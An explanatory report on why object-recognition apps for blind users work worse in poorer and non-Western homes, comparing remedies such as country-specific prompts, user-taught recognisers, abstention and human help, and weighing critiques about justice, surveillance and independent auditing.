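Kalluri and colleagues estimated how much of the accuracy gap between American and Asian photographs comes from differences in how often each object appears. When they used similar numbers of pictures for each object and dropped the rarest objects, the gap fell from 19.4 to 15.4 points, so most of it seems to come from differences in setting and appearance. Starting from larger models, including CLIP, raised accuracy but did not remove the need for labelled local pictures.

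These results are better evidence about geography than about poverty, because the photographs come from Flickr and have no income labels. A later team found that the "Asian" set also includes pictures from Kenya and Tanzania, and 43% of the pictures the team used from it came from Japan or China.

### Describing objects in words

CLIP compares a picture with text, so a developer can change the text without retraining the model. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024) adds knowledge about how objects look in each country to the text.

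The software usually compares a photograph of a squat toilet in Nepal with the description "a photo of a toilet". The simplest change is to add the country, making it "a photo of a toilet in Nepal". Researchers also asked GPT-3, a language model, which visual features help to identify a toilet in a photograph from Nepal, after showing it a worked example about a Japanese bathtub, which is short, deep and often wooden. Its answer included "squatting style", so one of the new descriptions mentions that style. The software scores the photograph against each description and averages the results.

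With invented numbers, suppose the picture's similarity is 0.23 to "toilet" and 0.24 to "shower", so that CLIP answers "shower". Three descriptions of a Nepalese toilet then score 0.28, 0.25 and 0.25, and three descriptions of a Nepalese shower score 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23:

toilet = (0.28 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.26

shower = (0.25 + 0.24 + 0.23) / 3 = 0.24

The answer changes to "toilet". Because of the averaging, one description that fits very well can make up for others that fit less well.

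The table gives results for one version of CLIP on 95 kinds of object from Dollar Street. Each figure is the percentage of first answers that were right, with every kind of object counting equally.

| Text given to CLIP | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name only | 46.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 |
| Name and country | 49.6 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| Name and general description | 48.8 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 64.2 |
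| Name and country-specific description | 49.6 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 65.2 |
| Name, country and country-specific description | 50.8 | 56.0 | 59.7 | 65.5 |

The fullest text raised accuracy in Africa by 3.9 points and narrowed the gap with Europe from 17.4 to 14.7 points. General descriptions that mention no country produced about half of the gain in Africa and did just as well as the fullest text in Asia. Knowledge of particular countries therefore explains only part of the improvement.

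Buettner and colleagues also tried a method that can be used without knowing where a picture was taken. They replaced the words "a photo of a" with strings of numbers that the software learned from 16 European photographs per object. During training, they kept the result close to an average of the descriptions for 49 countries outside Europe. Compared with one standard way of learning such numbers, accuracy rose by 2.5 points in low-income homes and 2.1 in high-income ones, which hardly changes the gap. Compared with another, it rose by 3.4 points in low-income homes and 0.7 in high-income ones.

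Their method did slightly better than a standard method trained on 12 photographs per object from Africa, Asia and the Americas, 1,140 in all. The saving is modest, since those photographs would cost about $1,230 at GeoDE's price per picture.

### Adding income or another language

*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024) added words about wealth, such as "from a poor country", to the text. It tested image search rather than object naming. The test was the same kind of Dollar Street test as in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, but with a multilingual relative of CLIP. The table shows the percentage of the right photographs that the model found. The first row is calculated from the paper's reported changes.

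| Words added to the search | Poorest homes | Richest homes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| A poor country or region | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| A rich country or region | 25.3 | 37.1 |
| Neutral words, such as "a home" | 23.9 | 38.4 |

Mentioning poverty removed the gap, but mostly by making results worse for rich homes. Each search returns a fixed number of pictures, so moving one up the list pushes another down. Even mentioning a rich country shifted results slightly towards poor homes, though neither this effect nor that of neutral words was statistically significant. Nwatu and colleagues suggest that any extra detail moves the model away from the standard version of an object, which it learned mainly from richer homes.

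The team also tried adding country names to the search text. With "Burundi", "Cameroon" or words for poverty added, the search found pit latrines that the plain English text had missed. "Liberia" and "Cameroon" also brought up leaves used as toilet paper. Adding a country's name improved results for its lower-income homes in 38 of 42 countries, and the benefit was concentrated in Africa.

Translating the text into a local language usually made results worse. Among lower-income homes, English did better in 35 of 39 countries, and the largest gain from translation in the other four was 1.5 points, for Swahili in Tanzania. This is probably because the translations were imperfect and training data in those languages is scarce. But translating captions before training helped in the Google DeepMind experiment.

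### When the app guesses where someone lives

Buettner's team gave CLIP the true country of each photograph. An app would have to get the country from the phone's location or guess it from the picture, and it couldn't learn from either how a particular family lives. Somebody in a well-equipped flat in Bujumbura, Burundi's largest city, would get descriptions that suit other homes in the country better than their own. In Nwatu's search test, adding the names of poor countries cut the share of photographs found from the richest homes by 22.5 points.

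The descriptions can also be stereotypes. GPT-3's descriptions of "homes" included mud and bright colours mostly for African countries and balconies for Europe and Asia, so they are little help in recognising a home with a balcony in Lagos. Buettner and colleagues warn that CLIP's representation of some countries is probably inadequate or exaggerated, and that a language model's descriptions can be wrong or biased. Relying on location also fails for migrants, whose kitchens may contain things that are rare in the country where they live.

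A safer design would compare the picture with descriptions from many countries at once and use location, if at all, only to break near-ties. It would also leave any guess about location out of its answer. A blind person who asks what they are holding needs to hear "clay pot" rather than "an object from a poor country".

### Teaching an app one's own objects

A teachable recogniser avoids guessing about the home because the user supplies the examples. Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *ORBIT*, built a dataset for developing such tools from 3,822 phone videos that 77 blind and low-vision people made of 486 objects. The system works in three steps:

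1. Before release, developers train it on many people's videos, so that it learns how to pick up a new object from a few examples.
2. The user records a few videos of each belonging and gives it a name.
3. The user points the phone at a scene, and the software says which of the taught objects it shows.

In one of the simplest versions, the software turns the example frames for each object into numbers and averages them. It then labels each new frame with the name of the object whose average is closest to the frame's own numbers.

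Massiceti and colleagues tested four methods on 17 people whose videos the developers had not used for training. The methods named an object correctly in 65% to 71% of video frames when it was on its own, but in only 50% to 54% when it lay among other things, as it usually would at home. Each person had taught the system about nine objects on average, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Results varied widely between people, and one method was right in only about 25% of frames for some users.

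In cluttered scenes, the most accurate method scored about three points higher than the method that used the least computation, but it needed about a hundred times as much computation to learn a user's objects. That trade-off matters for people with cheap phones. Training on blind people's own videos matters too. Accuracy on objects shown alone fell to between 43% and 61% when the same methods were trained on standard photo collections instead.

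Larger models are better starting points. In their 2023 study of CLIP, Massiceti and colleagues repeated their 20-name test on ORBIT's videos, this time giving the model text descriptions or five example images of each object. The figures are the percentage of correct answers for objects that help blind people, such as white canes and Braille devices.

| What CLIP received | Object alone | Object among other things |
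|---|---|---|
| Name only | 41.8 | 25.8 |
| Best set of text descriptions | 50.1 | 34.2 |
| Five example images | 86.2 | 54.5 |

Five pictures helped far more than any description, and more than five brought no significant further gain. With five pictures, the gap with ordinary objects almost closed when the object was alone (2.1 points), but it was still 14.6 points in clutter. Models trained on fewer than 100 million images still had much larger gaps.

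Neither study reports results by household income, and the ORBIT videos came from high-income countries. The method should still suit a charpai or a clay pot, because it needs no earlier examples of them, and the user can choose the local name. It is less useful to a visitor in an unfamiliar kitchen, who has not taught the app the objects there.

### How a blind user can judge the training pictures

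Someone who can't see the screen may film an empty table when trying to teach the app to recognize an object. Massiceti and colleagues chose videos over photographs partly because a moving camera is more likely to capture the object at some point. They asked people to start with the phone close to the object and then move it away.

Microsoft's *Find My Things* (2024) describes a tool that gives feedback during filming. The user records four short videos of an item from different angles and against different backgrounds, and the phone learns to recognise it within a couple of seconds. Eight blind and low-vision people aged 14 to 25 helped to design the tool. Because of their tests, the team chose to tell users when the item goes out of frame instead of making them follow sound cues. Microsoft does not describe similar warnings for blur or poor light. Users can check for such problems by moving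 the item and seeing whether the app finds it.

Microsoft released Find My Things to the public as part of Seeing AI. The release notes for version 5.3 introduce it for iPhones, and it was free in October 2024. Its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed. An unsigned glossary entry, A11y Paradise's *Find My Things*, mentions an Android version in Hindi and Indian English for the ORBIT-India project, but that version may have been only a research tool.

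The released tool helps users find their own belongings, such as keys, rather than identify unknown objects. The user picks an item from a list, scans the room, and follows sounds and vibrations to within arm's reach. This task is easier because the software looks for one known thing. A recogniser that always chooses from the objects it was taught will label a stranger's wallet "my wallet" if nothing else on the list fits better. Massiceti and colleagues left scenes that contain none of the user's objects to later research.

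### Saying "I don't know"

An app can withhold an answer when its confidence is low, as the one in Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment did. This can remove some right answers along with the wrong ones.

| | Richer home | Poorer home |
|---|---|---|
| Right names | 17 | 8 |
| Wrong names | 1 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 10 |

In the poorer home, the share of spoken names that are wrong falls from 40% to 20%, which makes the app safer. But the app now gives no name for half the objects, and the person hears 8 right names instead of 12.

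If an app declines to answer whenever its confidence is low, it could withhold more correct answers about some objects than others. In their 2023 study of CLIP, Massiceti and colleagues tested OWL-ViT, a model built on CLIP that finds objects in pictures. When it was right, its average confidence was 0.084 for ordinary objects but only 0.016 for objects that help blind people, such as white canes and Braille devices. When it was wrong, the average was 0.008 for both. A cut-off of 0.03 would probably remove most wrong answers, but also many correct ones about the objects that help blind people. The test covered only 20 objects, and none of its figures concern poor homes, but objects that are rare in training data for other reasons may have the same problem. Developers should check how often an app declines to answer in each group of homes, as well as how often it is wrong.

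### Asking for another picture, or asking the user

When a poor photograph causes the failure, asking the user for a better one is more useful than answering "I don't know". According to Microsoft's *Shrinking the 'data desert'* (2020), the researchers who built the VizWiz dataset were developing software that detects when a photograph is too blurred, dark or obstructed and suggests how to retake it. Gao and colleagues' tests show that this was still needed in 2026.

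Repeated attempts take time and effort. In ORBIT's *Session 3*, part of an online course on AI and accessibility, a woman called Laura describes looking for a particular cereal. She needed about six tries, turning the box and moving the phone, to learn that the first box was the wrong one. After three tries with the second box, she asked her partner. A message such as "the label is on the other side" would have helped her more than another description of the packaging.

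The app can also ask about something the user can check without sight. If soap and cheese score almost the same, it could ask whether the object smells of perfume. The answer adds information that the picture lacks, but the user has to answer an extra question. Like saying "I don't know", this won't help when the model scores a wrong label far above the others.

### Passing the question to a person

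The original VizWiz app passed questions to sighted people, and Be My Eyes still does. A person can ask the user to turn an object round, notice that the room is dark, or explain what a thing is for. Massiceti and colleagues take the popularity of such services as a sign that people still often need human help.

A volunteer in Ohio who answers a video call may be no better than the software at identifying a charcoal stove from Malawi, and may guess just as confidently. Matching users with volunteers who share their region or language would help, if enough are available. Video calls also need a good connection, and the volunteer may see private things, such as a bank card in a wallet. Asking a neighbour avoids some of these problems, but someone nearby has to be willing to help.

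### Which cause each remedy addresses

The table matches the remedies with the four causes of failure. Its entries are based on how each remedy works, not on a trial that compared the remedies in the same homes.

| Remedy | Object looks different | Unfamiliar setting | Dark or blocked view | Label does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labelled photographs | Yes | Yes, if they show ordinary rooms | Only if some are dark or blocked | Only with better labels |
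| Adaptation with unlabelled photographs | Intended, but no gain in GeoNet | Intended, but no gain in GeoNet | Not its purpose | No |
| Descriptions by country | Partly | Partly | No | Partly, if they mention local forms |
| Teaching by the user | Yes, for taught objects | Partly | Partly | Yes, the user chooses the name |
| "I don't know" or another picture | Can prevent a wrong answer | Can prevent a wrong answer | Yes, if a retake is possible | No |
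| Human help | Yes, if the person knows the object | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The remedies that developers can apply before release help least with poor light and blocked views. Both were over-represented among CLIP's errors in low-income homes, but GeoDE's rules excluded dark and obstructed pictures, and a better description of a dish brush can't reveal the half under a pan. Developers could commission photographs in dim, crowded kitchens. Until then, the user has to move the pan or turn on a lamp, and a blind user may need the app to say that the picture is too dark or the object is blocked.

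## Would equal accuracy be enough?

Bennett and Keyes would object to a visual assistance app even if it recognised objects equally well in every home. They argue that it could still take judgement away from its users, treat sight as better than the other senses and make surveillance easier to defend.

### Fairness and justice

Bennett and Keyes use "fair" to describe a system that treats similar cases alike, whether or not the person is disabled. If the results differ, developers treat the difference as a technical fault and try to fix it with more representative data or better handling of unusual cases. Closing the recognition gap between richer and poorer homes would be a fix of this kind.

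They take four objections to this approach from the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann. People who work on fairness try to raise the position of disadvantaged people without asking what more powerful people should give up. They need traits to be clearly defined, and disability often isn't. They usually consider one identity at a time, although a person can be blind, poor and an immigrant. They also look for discrimination in particular places, such as hiring, when the same standards affect people in the rest of their lives.

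The objection about single identities matters most for object recognition, as an invented example shows:

| Photographs from | Number | Named correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people in richer homes | 1,600 | 85 |
| Sighted people in poorer homes | 200 | 94 |
| Blind people in richer homes | 200 | 94 |
| Blind people in poorer homes | 50 | 54 |

The app's accuracy is 86% for both sighted and blind people, and for both richer and poorer homes. A developer who checked disability and income separately would find no gap, yet the app is wrong almost half the time for blind people in poorer homes. This is a reason to test combined groups, which a developer can do while keeping fairness as a goal.

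Bennett and Keyes ask instead for justice, by which they mean repairing past harm, examining who holds power and considering whether to release a technology at all. They want the work to centre on disabled people who are marginalised in several ways, because otherwise it may help only the most privileged. They accept that assistive technology has improved some disabled people's lives, but they don't say how a developer could tell whether a particular tool is just. This makes their proposal harder to apply than an accuracy target.

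### Who makes the judgement

A person using a white cane interprets what the cane touches. Bennett and Keyes worry that computer vision leaves this interpretation to software, which is often expensive, opaque and shaped by commercial interests. They expect people to defer to the software even when other information contradicts it.

Evidence on whether blind people trust these tools too much is mixed. *AI and Accessibility* (Morris, 2020) reports research in which blind people trusted automatic image captions too much, even when the captions made little sense. But many of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had become sceptical through use. One tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and dismissed its description because it included brands that the bar didn't sell. Others advised beginners to play with the apps and learn their weaknesses before relying on them. All 26 interviewees were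 frequent users, so newcomers may be more trusting.

For a bar of soap, the objection is much weaker if the app is accurate. Someone who accepts a correct name has lost little, and still decides what to do with the soap. But the company still chooses what the app mentions, and a correct name doesn't make up for leaving out other information the user needs. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that AI systems often omit product information that blind people need, such as nutrition labels.

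### Sight as the standard

Bennett and Keyes also argue that computer vision, even when companies deploy it fairly, reinforces the idea that vision is the superior sense. They want researchers to put as much effort into tools that build on touch and hearing as into computer vision.

Tang and colleagues add that sighted crowd workers usually write the descriptions that count as correct, often without knowing how blind people will use them. Designers' assumptions can also be wrong. For example, many navigation systems treat the widest open space as the best route, but blind people use objects along the way as cues, so an open route may be harder to follow.

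This objection is weak when the task is naming soap. A person may already be able to identify the bar by touch and smell, but those don't reveal the brand, which an app can read on the wrapper. Tang and colleagues accept that a single objective answer may be enough when someone wants the brand of a product in a clear, complete photograph.

The objection is stronger when applied to research priorities. Alharbi and colleagues cite a review in which 82% of studies of smart assistive technology for visual access did not involve blind people. It also found a mismatch between the tasks researchers chose and those blind people wanted help with, such as filling in paper forms, and more accurate object names would not correct that.

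### From objects to faces

Bennett and Keyes foresee people defending surveillance technology because it is useful to blind people, and shaming those who question it. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes a related pattern that the scholar Mara Mills calls the "assistive pretext". A developer presents a technology as an aid for disabled people, then turns to a larger market and sometimes abandons the original users. Bennett co-wrote the AI Now report, so it isn't independent support for her argument.

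Meta's plans for its smart glasses come close to what they predicted. According to MacRumors (2026), an internal memo showed that Meta had planned to offer a face recognition feature called Name Tag at a conference for the blind before releasing it to the public. The conference release did not happen. Horne (2026) reports in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that WIRED found unreleased code for the feature in Meta's app in June 2026. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology.

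Aboulafia (2026) writes in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* that Meta later deleted the code. She accuses the company of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse", but accepts that some blind people find the glasses useful. She also points out that only a small light shows the glasses are recording, and many blind passers-by can't see it. Morris cites research showing that people are more tolerant of wearable cameras when the wearer has a disability, so the pretext could work.

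This evidence is about recognising people. Recognising a bar of soap does not identify anyone, and a developer can improve recognition of soap in poor homes without adding face recognition. But recognising objects and recognising people are not completely separate, because the same camera may record other people in the room, and software that recognises a family's belongings could help someone guess their income or religion.

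Limits on face matching and on storing pictures would address these risks better than a change in accuracy, but someone has to enforce them. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a face recognition system in Buenos Aires that the law restricted to a list of fugitives. Court-ordered examinations found that its operators had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

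### Does more data strengthen the idea of the normal?

Jutta Treviranus, a scholar of inclusive design, has a different objection to repairing data. Whittaker and colleagues recount how she tested models for guiding self-driving vehicles on footage of a friend who often pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair. All the models would have run her friend over. The developers told Treviranus that the models were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. She later tested improved versions, which would have run her friend over "with greater confidence". She presumed that these models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and so predicted that this one would go the other way.

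More data can reinforce a model's usual prediction or help it learn the exceptions, depending on the model. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 clips of wheelchairs, ten of which show a chair moving backwards. If the collection grows to 100,000 clips with the same mix, 1,000 will show backward movement. A simple model that looks only at which way a chair faces will still predict forward movement, with firmer evidence that this is right 99% of the time. A better model could use the 1,000 unusual clips to learn what pushing a chair backwards looks like.

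In tests on household objects, a hundredfold increase in web training data hardly changed one large model's accuracy gap between poorer and richer homes. Other models' gaps shrank after training on worldwide data with translated captions or on Dollar Street itself.

Whittaker and colleagues, not Treviranus, wrote that no amount of additional data can solve the problem. These results count against that statement, which is too strong for household objects. Treviranus's story is a warning about adding more of the same data. She doesn't give the number of models or describe their training, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

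Her concern also applies to labels. Adding thousands of photographs of clay pots labelled "refrigerator" could raise a model's score on Dollar Street, but the electric refrigerator would still be the standard, and the pot would be an odd version of it.

### The costs of refusing

Many blind people want these tools. In Meta's publicity piece *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026), a veteran who lost his sight in Iraq describes his glasses reading him a restaurant menu on a night out with his wife. In CBS News' *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community*, a legally blind athlete says the glasses make everyday tasks faster and leave her less tired. These are selected examples, one of them from the company that sells the glasses, but they agree with the survey in which most visually impaired respondents used AI for visual assistance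 or would consider it.

Refusing the technology would also do harm, much of it to disabled people. A blind person without an app may have to find a sighted helper to read the label on a tin, while sighted people go on using cameras. Aestumanda's *Calling smart glasses ‘predator technology’ ignores disabled people who rely on them* (2026) accepts that the privacy concerns are real but argues that blanket restrictions could take away safety and independence. Banning only face matching would still let blind people use apps to read menus and tins.

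The National Federation of the Blind (2026) took a similar approach to delivery robots at its convention in July. It asked the makers to work with blind people and make the robots usable without sight, but did not ask for a ban. None of the titles of the 16 resolutions mentions object recognition apps, so the titles don't show what the organisation thinks of these apps.

Another advantage of accuracy is that outsiders can check it. Two teams can photograph the same objects and compare the answers, but measuring whether an app has made sight seem superior is much harder. If a company publishes its accuracy by household income, critics can test those figures.

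Morris accepts both the benefits and the risks, and adds practical demands that equal accuracy alone would not meet. One is inclusivity, meaning that a system works for diverse users, including blind people, whose photographs differ from those of sighted people. Another is reliability suited to the task. An image search engine can show a doubtful label at little risk, but a system guiding a blind pedestrian needs much higher confidence before it speaks. Accuracy of 90% could therefore be enough for sorting holiday photos but dangerously low for identifying medicines.

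She also asks companies not to create false expectations. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates claims about medical treatments, but Morris found no equivalent rules in 2020 for promises about apps that affect users' health and well-being. Some companies do give warnings. Envision, which designs smart glasses for blind users, advises against using smart glasses as a main navigation tool, according to an AFP story carried by Philstar (2026). The Express Tribune's version of the story, *Smart glasses find purpose among blind users* (2026), reports that none of the leading makers of smart glasses designed them with blind users in mind.

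### Who collects the images and chooses the names

People who live in a home know what its objects are for and what the family calls them, so they should help collect the pictures. Some of these contributors should be blind. Morris advises against having sighted people simulate blindness with a blindfold, because someone who has been blind for years has skills that a beginner lacks. She also warns that people with rare disabilities are easier to identify in supposedly anonymous data, so contributors need privacy protection as well as pay.

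GeoDE paid for each photograph, while Dollar Street's families received at most a small gift. Filming one's belongings to teach an app to recognise them is also work, and Tang and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such methods shifts responsibility onto disabled users. A better app may be enough reward if the videos serve only the person who made them, but the case for payment is much stronger if the company also uses them to improve a product it sells to others.

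The people who choose the labels need to know both the objects and the users. Tang and colleagues describe a project that asked blind and low-vision people what they wanted to know about products, then relabelled existing datasets to match. For a Malawian charcoal stove, the obvious people to ask are blind Malawians, because blind Americans might not recognise the stove and sighted Malawians might not know what a blind cook needs to hear about it.

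### Who tests the apps where people use them

Independent testing is scarce in many of the regions where recognition is weakest. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems by anyone other than the developer. Their count covers ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. About ten to fifteen of these meet the strictest definition of an audit. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

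None of these was an audit of a visual assistance app. One tested hospital software in Brazil that predicts which patients will get worse. The closest cases are two Indian studies, which found that commercial face-analysis services did much worse on Indian faces than on Western benchmarks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for Eticas, an auditing organisation that would benefit from more demand for audits, and they may have missed some reports. But even twice as many would be few compared with the 234 public-sector algorithms that researchers have documented in Latin America alone.

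They blame a lack of funding, since no major funder of important AI systems in these regions requires independent evaluation. Evaluators can also be refused access, which prevented Amnesty International from completing an audit of a government system in the Indian state of Telangana.

Visual assistance apps are easier to test, because anyone with a suitable phone can photograph a bar of soap and write down the app's answer. The main expense would be paying local people, including blind users, to repeat the test whenever a company changes its model. Consumer organisations could do this work. For *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, Consumer Reports had a legally blind recording artist try Meta's glasses while travelling around the United States, though it says this was not a formal product evaluation. A blind person in Lagos or Dhaka would learn more from a formal test in homes there, with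 published results broken down by household income.
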